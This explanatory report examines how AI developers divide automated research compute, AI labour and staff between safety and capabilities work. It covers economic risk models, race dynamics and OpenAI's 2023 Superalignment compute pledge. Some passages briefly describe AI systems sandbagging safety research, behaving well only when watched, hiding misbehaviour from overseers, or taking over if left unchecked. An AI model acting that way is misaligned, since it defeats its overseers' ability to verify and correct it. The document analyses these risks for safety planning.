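# How AI developers divide automated research capacity between safety and capabilities

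## What is being divided, and why the division matters

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do part of the work of building better ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of the most capable models already rely on it. Their staff give tasks to agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out a job in many steps with limited human direction. An agent might write the code for an experiment, run it, find the bug that made it crash and summarise the results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has the equivalent of a research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

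A system that can do AI research can be used for capabilities research, which helps make models more able or cheaper to build, or for safety research, which helps make them less likely to cause serious harm. Does faster AI research benefit safety automatically, or only if developers direct the new capacity to safety research?

The division matters partly because capacity is limited. Safety research, capabilities research and the products that bring in money all run on the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) states that a unit of computing power used for safety research neither serves customers nor advances the frontier.

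### Four things a developer hands out

A developer that wants to favour one kind of research can give it four things: computing power for experiments, the labour of AI agents, early access to its newest model, and the attention of its human researchers.

Computing power (compute, for short) is usually counted in hours of chip time. Researchers need it because AI is largely an experimental science, and testing a training method requires training something with it. AI labour is the work agents do: reading papers, proposing methods, writing code. Agents run on chips too, and chip time spent running them can't also be spent testing their ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, uses "compute" only for the chips that run automated researchers, and leaves a full account of compute's other roles to future work.

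Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why neither labour nor compute can replace the other. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas are good, and chips are useless without ideas to test. Tadepalli takes a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a safety team that gets three times as many agents but no extra compute for experiments increases its output by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. To triple its output through labour alone, it would need more than seven times as much labour.

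Those exponents describe software progress in general, and safety research may well have different ones. Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute is a poor measure of total effort (reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, IT之家, 2026). The number of agents may limit a safety team's work long before compute does.

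Early access to new models is easier to overlook. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop of researchers and policy experts, that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Each new generation could take on tasks that had previously needed a person. Extra copies of last year's model are a poor substitute for the new one, because if the older model fails at a task, a thousand copies of it will probably fail too. A company could give its safety teams the new model first or last. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, accordingly treats a delay on the internal use of new models as a restriction separate from a cap on research compute.

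People's time is also divided between safety and capabilities. Greenblatt's formula combines human and AI labour, which obscures the agents' continuing need for supervision. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over six months of 2026, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A company can start another hundred agents in minutes, but it can't as quickly find or train someone who can tell a real alignment result from a plausible bad one. Automating routine coding does free some of researchers' time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they could spend that time overseeing AI systems, but adds in a footnote that they might spend it advancing capabilities instead.

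A developer could announce a large compute budget for safety and still leave safety research under-resourced by assigning its best model and best people to other work.

### Safety research and capabilities research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists alignment (making an AI system behave as its developers intend and remain open to human correction), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), and testing and evaluation as safety research. One clear example is an interpretability project that looks for the internal signals that accompany deception. Another is Anthropic's project that built automated alignment researchers from its model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent works on a single alignment failure. It searches the literature, proposes a fix, trains a target model for about half an hour on one chip, checks the score on safety benchmarks, and tries again.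 Anthropic rejects any fix that significantly damages the model's general abilities.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists two kinds of capabilities research: experiments to improve algorithms and data, and the training of more capable AIs. A team that tests whether a new algorithm reaches the same score with half the compute is therefore doing capabilities research, and so is a team training the company's next flagship model.

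Plenty of research advances both safety and capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. It is an alignment method because it makes a model do more of what people want, but it was also key to training the early AI assistants, and so to turning language models into products. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses this example in *An Alien Mind* (2026) to argue that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. Capabilities work has also helped safety research. Advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model's chain of thought, which means reading its written reasoning for signs of trouble.

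If Pachocki is right, the split between the two kinds of research is partly artificial, and some spending on capabilities also improves safety. But a company that wanted to present its capabilities research as safety research would say the same thing. People who want to limit capabilities research therefore tend to classify doubtful cases as capabilities. Dean and Larsen put work with both effects in that category, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities than count capabilities work as harmless.

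Chan and colleagues include safety work in "AI R&D", while Toner and colleagues use the phrase only for work that improves capabilities. The safety share, the fraction of a total that goes to safety research, depends on which total is used. In the reference case of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a developer puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, so its safety share is 5% of all compute but about 9% of research compute.

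### Why the order of arrival matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. A society that cannot stop a dangerous technology may still be able to develop protection against it first. Chan and colleagues apply the idea to automated research. AI forecasting might help predict when and how malicious actors will attack with, say, a biological weapon. If forecasting is easier to automate than the development of AI capabilities that help those actors, automation leaves the world better defended at any given level of danger. If it is harder, automation increases the danger faster than it improves the defenses.

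If everything sped up equally, dangers and the protections against them would arrive in the same order but closer together. This would help when the danger comes first, because the period without protection would be shorter, but it would hurt when the protection comes first, because there would be less time to put it in place.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 units of research capacity and assigns 6 to safety and 94 to capabilities. The safety share is close to Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Each unit initially produces one unit of research output, and AI then multiplies what a unit can produce.

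| Case | Safety output | Capabilities output | Capabilities output per unit of safety output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 | 94 | 15.7 |
| AI triples both, same division | 18 | 282 | 15.7 |
| AI doubles safety and quadruples capabilities, same division | 12 | 376 | 31.3 |
| The same multipliers, safety share raised to 11.3% | 22.6 | 354.7 | 15.7 |

When AI triples the output of both safety and capabilities research, the ratio between them stays at 6 to 94, but the gap grows from 88 units to 264. Whether that is worse depends on whether the ratio or the gap matters.

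When AI multiplies capabilities work by 4 and safety work by only 2, safety output doubles but falls relative to capabilities output. To restore the old ratio of 6/94, the developer has to raise the safety share. Call the new share s. Safety output is then 2 × s and capabilities output is 4 × (1 − s). Setting their ratio equal to 6/94 gives s/(1 − s) = 12/94, so s = 12/106, or about 11.3%, nearly double the original 6%.

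This reduces capabilities output by only about 6%, from 376 units to about 355, which is still almost four times what it was before AI. The loss grows if the gap between the multipliers widens. If capabilities work sped up ten times as much as safety work, the developer would need a safety share of about 39%.

The multipliers of 4 and 2 are invented, but there is reason to expect a difference in that direction. Agents improve fastest on work that can be scored, and Chan and colleagues argue that safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because an AI system might hide its misbehaviour. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-quantify ones. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had a benchmark to determine whether a fix worked, but many safety questions have no such benchmark. But Chan and colleagues found it unclear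 whether AI raises productivity more for safety teams or for other teams, and they recommend that companies start tracking the difference.

### What a ratio leaves out

Safety may not need a ratio at all. Perhaps it needs a fixed amount of knowledge. Say that making a certain class of model safe takes 60 units of safety output, and that the class arrives after 940 units of capabilities output. If the figures in the table are yearly, then before AI the knowledge and the models both arrive in year ten. With both kinds of work tripled, both arrive after three years and four months, still together. Here the ratio is a good guide. But if the developer is willing to stop short of the dangerous models and wait, almost any safety share will do eventually, and faster research simply shortens the wait. (Formal models of the division add a further wrinkle: safety knowledge lasts, so work done early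 lowers the risk at every later stage.)

Safety may also need calendar time. Suppose it takes five years to see how deployed systems go wrong, pass a law and train the inspectors. That work would fit into ten years but not into three years and four months, whatever the developer does with its safety share. Chan and colleagues raise this worry about institutions in general, which already take years to understand and respond to a new technology and may not speed up when research does. They acknowledge that fast progress could also prompt policymakers to act. Even so, this looks like the most serious gap in the example, because AI could speed up both kinds of research equally, leaving the ratio unchanged, and still make the world less safe.

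The amount of safety knowledge needed may also grow along the way. OpenAI itself warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### The hope and the doubt

Optimists think automation will solve the problem it creates. OpenAI writes that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," and gives this as part of its reason for building one. Copies of a good automated researcher could work in parallel and around the clock as long as there were chips to run them, so a developer could expand its alignment effort far faster than it could by hiring. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has chosen not to push its models' ability in mathematics research as far as it could, because it considers self-improving AI and automated alignment research more urgent.

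Fortune (2026) reports that many AI safety experts fear self-improving AI, while some people expect it to produce a breakthrough on safety. OpenAI says that it cannot assume safety will keep pace, and that it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

Even if an agent can do good alignment research, the same agent can do capabilities research, and the developer has to choose between them. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a profit-maximising developer assigns its labour and compute to get the most total research output. Such a developer has no particular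 reason to set agents aside for safety.

Some safety research pays for itself. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, and human feedback training was good business as well as alignment work. Developers will probably fund such research for commercial reasons, without any pledge or rule. They have much less commercial reason to find out whether a model would still behave well if it believed nobody was watching, because a model that behaves well only when observed can sell well until its unobserved behavior causes harm.

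## Models of how the division affects risk

If companies fund only the safety research that pays for itself, a rule or pledge that raised the safety share would lead to more of it. Economists have built models to estimate how much this would reduce risk, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from. The most detailed model is in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The model follows one developer through a dangerous period of development and calculates the probability of catastrophe, defined here as a permanent loss of human control over AI, under different divisions of the developer's compute.

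### How the model works

The stretch begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts in every field. Gan's model measures capability with an index F, which runs from 0 to 1 between those two points. At each moment the developer gives a share x of its compute to capabilities research, a share s to safety research and a share i to customers:

x + s + i = 1

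The total amount of compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the developer does with it. Capability advances at

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Gan sets it to 1/2, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. φ(F) stands for how productive research is with a model of capability F, and this is where AI labour comes in. For the same compute, research at the end of the stretch goes ten times as fast as at the start, because a stronger model is doing it.

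Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × [1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 0.05)]

The bracketed term equals 1 when the safety share is 5%. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns some things just by studying the models it has deployed. The other half requires dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns.

The danger at any moment is a hazard, meaning the probability per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet:

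hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The first part, h(F), is the danger of having a system of capability F in use. It builds up over time, because each month brings new chances for misuse or for the system to act against its developers' intentions. The second part builds up with each unit of capability gained, because training a stronger model is risky however slowly the developer does it. Knowledge from safety research reduces both parts. A year of this research at the 5% share cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

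So slowing capabilities research raises risk in one way and lowers it in another. The world spends more months at each dangerous level of capability, but researchers know more about safety when it gets there.

With the reference split (50% capabilities, 5% safety, 45% customers), the developer takes 18 months to get through the stretch, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Capability reaches its halfway point only after about 15 months, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

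### Moving five points of compute to safety

Suppose the developer moves 5 percentage points of its compute from capabilities research to safety research and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The safety share doubles from 5% to 10%, while the capabilities share falls from 50% to 45%. At any given date and level of capability, capabilities research is then about 5% slower, because √(45/50) is about 0.95. The whole stretch takes 18.6 months instead of 18.

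Doubling the safety share makes safety knowledge grow only about a fifth faster, because the bracket in the knowledge equation rises from 1 to 1/2 + 1/2 × √2, or about 1.21. By the end, safety knowledge reaches 1.93 instead of 1.55, which makes a system of the same capability about a third less dangerous per month.

Over the whole stretch, the equations give a catastrophe probability of about 63%, down from 75%. If the developer had taken the five percentage points from customers instead, capability would have advanced on its original schedule and the probability would have been about 65%. The extra safety research therefore accounts for most of the reduction, and the delay in capability accounts for the rest.

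### Who should give up compute, and when

Gan mainly asks who should pay for extra safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a regulator that looks for the division with the lowest risk under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late.

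Taking a unit of compute from capabilities research reduces hazard about 25% more than taking it from customers, because delaying capabilities gives safety knowledge more time to grow. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capabilities research will free up when it is finished.

The value of that released compute depends on how much of it customers can use. Gan considers two extremes. If customers could use all of it, their share would jump from 45% to 95%, and postponing the jump would deprive them of a lot of service. Taking compute from customers would then remove more hazard per unit of service lost than taking it from capabilities research (0.084 against 0.062), so the compute for extra safety research should come from customers. If customers could use none of the released compute, a delay would deprive them of little service. Taking compute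 from capabilities research would then remove 0.111 per unit of service lost, so capabilities research should give up compute as well. The answer changes when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the stretch ends.

That threshold is sensitive to how quickly extra services lose their value to customers, which Gan has to assume. In the main case, the value of services grows with the square root of their quantity. With a fourth root instead, capabilities research should give up compute even if customers could use every chip. If value grows with the quantity to the power 3/4, customers should give up compute even if they could use none of what capabilities research would release. The answer also flips if capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute, and published estimates of companies' spending range from below to above that share. If the regulator is willing to let customers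 lose more than about 30% of their services, they have so little compute left that taking more hurts them badly, and taking it from capabilities research does less harm in every case. On this model, a regulator prepared to give up a lot for safety should therefore slow capabilities research, and the 63.5% figure matters only for modest efforts.

The benefit of doing safety work early is a more robust finding. If the safety share is constant, compute taken from customers within the 11.5% limit can raise it to at most 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Taking the same amount of service from customers early lowers it to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the early schedule lowers it to 14%. Early work helps more because knowledge gained in month two protects against all later risks, while knowledge gained in month seventeen protects only during the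 last few weeks. Diverting a given share of compute early also takes far less service from customers, because total compute grows eightfold over the 18 months and the models improve.

The "early" period of higher safety investment covers most of the calendar time. The best schedule Gan found puts over a third of compute into safety at the start and reduces the share in steps, returning it to 5% when capability is halfway to its endpoint, in month 15 of 18. A simpler schedule, with about 26% for the first twelve months and 5% after that, does almost as well.

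### When safety research also speeds up capabilities

The main case assumes that safety research never advances capabilities. The history of human feedback training suggests that it sometimes does, so Gan also tries a version with a spillover, in which each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as 0.2 units of capabilities research would.

With a constant safety share of 14.5%, the spillover raises the probability of catastrophe only slightly, from about 58% to 59%. It has a larger effect on how much safety research the regulator could justify. Because the spillover brings better models to customers sooner, they lose less from safety research. A regulator who knew this could have chosen a higher safety share and lowered the probability by about five more percentage points.

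Gan compares uncertainty about whether safety research speeds up capabilities with uncertainty about how productive safety research is. Without such spillovers, a regulator who has to fix the shares before learning how productive safety research is does almost as well as one who already knows, within 0.15 percentage points in the cases tested. This regulator would therefore rather learn whether safety research speeds up capabilities than how well it works. However, the spillover figure of 0.2 is invented, and spillovers from real projects probably range from almost nothing to far more. A regulator would then need to know which projects have large spillovers.

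### Which assumptions carry the result

These probabilities follow from the risks that Gan assumed. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls 75% the top of a range and uses 25% as the lower case. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10%. If the starting risk is 10%, devoting compute to safety early lowers it to about 5%. Changing the starting risk in this way does not change the preferred division of compute, because it multiplies the hazard by the same factor everywhere.

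The productivity of safety research matters much more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* tests one fixed division (50% to capabilities, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers) under several assumptions about safety research, while holding the underlying danger constant.

| Assumption | Catastrophe probability at full speed | With a 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 58% |
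| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Knowledge from the start loses half its protective effect by the end | 87% | 77% |
| Learning depends on the amount of safety compute as well as the share | 59% | 35% |
| After the end, a quarter of the monthly danger continues | 96% | 85% |
| After the end, all of the monthly danger continues | 99.98% | 99.25% |

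Extra safety spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by 17 percentage points in the main case, and by about one point if safety research is a quarter as productive. Nobody has measured the productivity figure of 0.086, which comes from a single judgment. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of independent risk assessments and government caps on risk would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a twelve-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, and calculates how productive that research must be to have that effect. If Gan had assumed that the pause cut the risk only to 50%, the best early-spending schedule would leave it at 58% instead of 51%.

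The last two rows of the table are also worrying. Gan's main case assumes that the danger ends with the stretch, perhaps because an expert-level AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues, 18 months of good behaviour may not help much.

Permanently moving compute from capabilities research to safety research can increase risk. This happens if safety research produces no knowledge and existing systems are dangerous in every month of use, because the move then only keeps the world at each dangerous level of capability for longer. Few people think safety research is that unproductive, but the delay stops helping at a much higher productivity, about 16% of Gan's figure. Below that level, extra safety compute still lowers the risk, but the reduction is larger if the compute is taken from serving customers than from capabilities research.

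The case for moving some compute to safety, and for doing it early, still holds under most of these changes, but the size of the benefit varies.

### Why companies underfund safety

Gan's regulator seeks the lowest risk possible within its limits, but a company has other aims. Suppose three companies each expect to make $100 billion if all goes well, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three. A safety project that lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to the company that pays for it, $3 billion to the three companies together, and far more to everyone else. If the project costs $2 billion, no company will fund it alone, though all three would gain from splitting the bill.

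Capabilities research, by contrast, raises a company's chance of beating its rivals, which is worth a great deal to that company. But it lowers the rivals' chances by the same amount, so this part of the benefit cancels out across the three companies. Each company therefore has reason to spend too little on safety and too much on capabilities, even if its managers take the danger seriously and care only about their own shareholders.

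*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Several firms race to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. Customers play no part in the model, so every extra unit of safety comes out of speed. When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk rises.

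In the model, winning is also worth having when the industry is small, but above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. If this is right, a company's continued investment is weak evidence that its leaders think the technology is safe. It would also explain how the same leaders can call for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds every firm removes the reason to skimp on safety.

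In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number of firms, extra resources can lower the risk because each firm has room for safety as well as speed, while above that number they raise it. Cheap AI labour is a kind of extra resource for every company that has it, so on this reading faster AI research could help safety without any rule or pledge, but only in an industry with few enough competitors. The model is highly simplified, and nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below the critical number.

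A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), keeps the equations above but has three competing companies choose how much compute to give to capabilities research, with the safety share fixed at 5%. When the companies race, they finish in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to about 4%. If they still raced but each had to adopt a 25% safety share, it would fall only to about 54%.

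This comparison suggests that a safety share is a weak substitute for slowing down, but the common rule is extremely strict. For the stretch to last 69 months while compute doubles every six, the arrival equation implies that capabilities research gets only about 0.06% of compute. That is close to a halt, offset by almost three thousandfold growth in the total stock of compute. The 4% figure also requires safety research to stay as productive for nearly six years as Gan assumes it is at the start, so it depends even more than the 51% figure on the unmeasured productivity of safety research.

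Gan also asks whether companies race because of the shared danger or the prize for winning. Removing the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when the full-speed risk is 75%, and 69% when it is 25%. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% and 44% of the gap, respectively. These results partly reflect how he set up the model. He chose the strength of the competition so that racing companies would put half their compute into capabilities research. The shared danger and ordinary impatience explain only a small part of such a high share, so the prize has to explain the rest.

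The two models differ on how much one company could improve matters by going first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to more safety can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit of the common rule is lost. How rivals respond depends on how the prize works, so theory alone can't settle the disagreement. In both models, rivals have no reason to respond to a commitment they don't believe.

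Using AI labour to speed up safety research doesn't necessarily end a race between developers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed what current safety knowledge can handle. In some cases the firms can sustain a pause while safety catches up. But a race can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the maximum rate of capabilities progress, because racing is still each firm's best response if it expects the other to race.

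*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early when being first brings an advantage, but can also lead them to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments. *The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that a race stops only if companies bear the cost of a catastrophe, and derives the legal liability this would require. A court could probably not collect damages after such a catastrophe, so the liability would likely have to apply beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

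### Redirecting AI labour later

Companies accused of spending too little on safety now can reply that AI will do most of the safety research later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a careful argument for this kind of plan in *AI for AI safety*. He uses the title phrase for any strategy that relies on future AI labour to deal with the alignment problem, without waiting for human researchers to make a breakthrough.

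Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI labour makes AI more capable, which makes the labour better. In the other, AI labour makes it possible to use more capable systems safely, and those systems then do more for safety. He thinks that if the first loop runs on huge amounts of fast AI labour while the second has to wait for people, disaster is likely unless developers hold capabilities back for a long time. So he wants as much AI labour as possible in the second loop. Besides doing alignment research, AI could help forecast risks, secure the world's computers against rogue systems, and verify that companies or countries are keeping to agreed limits.

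The argument for holding back capabilities research later rather than sooner rests on what Carlsmith calls a sweet spot, a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet able, given the precautions in place, to disempower humanity. Suppose a developer can hold capabilities research back for only six months in total. If it does so before the sweet spot, people will do most of the safety research in that time. If it waits until the sweet spot, thousands of good automated researchers might do the work. Carlsmith doesn't treat this argument as decisive, since early restraint could also make later restraint easier by giving people practice at coordinating.

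Ajeya Cotra, who funded technical safety research at Open Philanthropy and later joined the evaluator METR, takes seriously the plan to use AI labour for safety work, but is worried about it. She told the 80,000 Hours careers podcast that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely increasingly on the AIs themselves. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarises the plan as moving a substantial part of AI labour from further acceleration to protective work once AI begins to automate AI research. Until that period, which Cotra calls "crunch time", she would concentrate on work that takes a long time however much labour is available.

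This seems to contradict Gan's advice to spend early, but the two are compatible if AI later makes safety research productive enough. In the main version of Gan's model, raising safety's share of compute relative to customers' over time can make sense only if safety research becomes more than about 3.2 times as productive over the period. Even that isn't always enough, because knowledge gained late protects against less of the risk. For comparison, he assumes that capabilities research becomes ten times as productive. The case for waiting therefore depends on AI speeding up safety research several times over, and it is weaker if the danger arrives before the AI labour is available. Experiments are needed to find out how much AI labour safety research can absorb.

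Carlsmith sees several ways for the plan to fail. AI systems might become dangerous before they become useful for safety, or progress might be so fast that the period when they are useful but not yet dangerous lasts only weeks. People might be unable to tell good safety research from bad. A misaligned system might deliberately do poor safety work while doing good capabilities work, which would make the division of labour on paper meaningless. Some critics conclude that human researchers must make fundamental progress on alignment first. Carlsmith discusses the question at more length in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Cotra argues that checking everything the AIs produce slows safety research down, while leaving it unchecked may give the AIs the power to take over.

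A more ordinary objection is that a company gives up no chips, agents or products when it announces a plan to redirect labour later. It has to give something up only at crunch time, when keeping the promise would sacrifice the most progress. In Gan's model, half of the developer's compute advances capability about 28 times as fast at the end of the stretch as at the start, so diverting it from capabilities research for a week at the end sacrifices about 28 times as much progress. A rival's lead would also be hardest to recover from at that point, and the company could most easily persuade itself that one more improvement would make its automated safety researchers better too.

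80,000 Hours' introduction to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, an interview recorded in October 2025, noted that none of the companies had committed to redirecting any particular fraction of their AI labour. Unless a company specifies a fraction and a starting point, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping its promise to redirect labour, and rivals have little reason to slow down in response.

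A company might sincerely intend to redirect its AI labour and still find, when the time comes, that its rivals haven't redirected theirs. Carlsmith thinks people are right to be sceptical of a developer that races to the brink of danger and promises to slow down at the last moment. A company could make its promise more believable by redirecting a stated share of its AI labour now, while that still means giving up fairly little, and publishing how much it has moved.

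## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute

OpenAI made a promise of roughly this kind in July 2023, when agents could do very little research. It set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, and said the work would get a fifth of the company's compute. Journalists, former employees and five US senators have since tried to find out whether it got that much.

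### The team and its plan

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike wrote that over four years the company would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The two would lead a new Superalignment team. Most of OpenAI's existing alignment team moved into it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), so the compute was arguably a bigger change than the staffing.

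The team wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Without enough compute to run many copies, the team could have made little use of such a system. The pledge was therefore an early promise about automated research as well as about compute.

OpenAI described three steps towards the first such researcher. The team would train it on tasks too hard for people to grade, with other AI systems helping to grade them, and study how training on tasks people can check affects behaviour on tasks they can't. The team would then check whether the resulting model was aligned by automating the search for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

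*OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a 2023 commentary, objects that a human-level AI researcher already sounds like a dangerous system, so the team would probably face some of the hard problems at the first step. For example, if training punishes the bad behaviour that overseers detect, the model may learn to hide it.

OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. It added in a footnote that solving them would include convincing other researchers with evidence and arguments, but it set no such test for whether it had met its compute pledge.

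### How much is a fifth?

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, but did not disclose the total in its announcement. Developers' compute grows quickly, so a fifth of the 2023 total soon becomes a small part of what the company owns or rents.

Suppose OpenAI's 2023 stock can deliver 100 units of compute a year and its capacity triples every year, which is a little slower than the growth in Gan's model. The company then has 100 units in the first year of the pledge, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. Each percentage below is a share of that year's capacity.

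| What "20%" could mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's output of the 2023 stock, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| The same 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |

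The most generous reading gives alignment forty times as much compute as the least generous. Many people understood the pledge in the most generous way, although "to date" seems to rule that out. The South China Morning Post left those two words out of its report on the announcement. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Counting those chips would make the 2023 stock larger and raise the figure in every row except the top one.

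Staff apparently didn't know which reading was right either. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, Fortune, 2024) quoted a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%, and that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Growth in OpenAI's total compute also makes the pledge easier to meet later. On the numbers above, OpenAI could give alignment no compute for three years and then provide all 20 units in the fourth year with less than three days of its total capacity. Even the 80 units would take about eleven days. But if Gan is right about using compute early, late compute is also less useful for safety.

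### What the team received

Kahn's report appeared in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and relied on about six unnamed people who knew the team's work. They said that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, that it got a far smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, usually delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

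The sources were anonymous former colleagues of a team that had just collapsed, so they may well have had grievances, but they also had reasons to keep quiet. Some feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing their OpenAI equity, which the company's exit agreements at the time let it take back from departing employees who criticised it. The sources all agreed on the main point but disagreed about when the shortage began, which makes a coordinated story less likely.

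The team may have stayed below 20% because its roughly 25 people couldn't use a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, and a new team takes time to design large experiments. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI turned down the team's requests when it was so far below 20%. The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

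Leike's account is the most important because he led the team and spoke under his own name. He resigned in May 2024 and explained why in a series of public posts. Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI governance, has reproduced parts of them. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Of his team's last few months he wrote, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute". This confirms a shortage but not its size, since Leike gave no percentage.

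Two years later, in April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI which, according to the newsletter Tech Brew, found that the team had received only around 1 to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. If an old chip does a third as much work per hour as a new one, 2% of the chip hours amounts to about 0.7% of the work.

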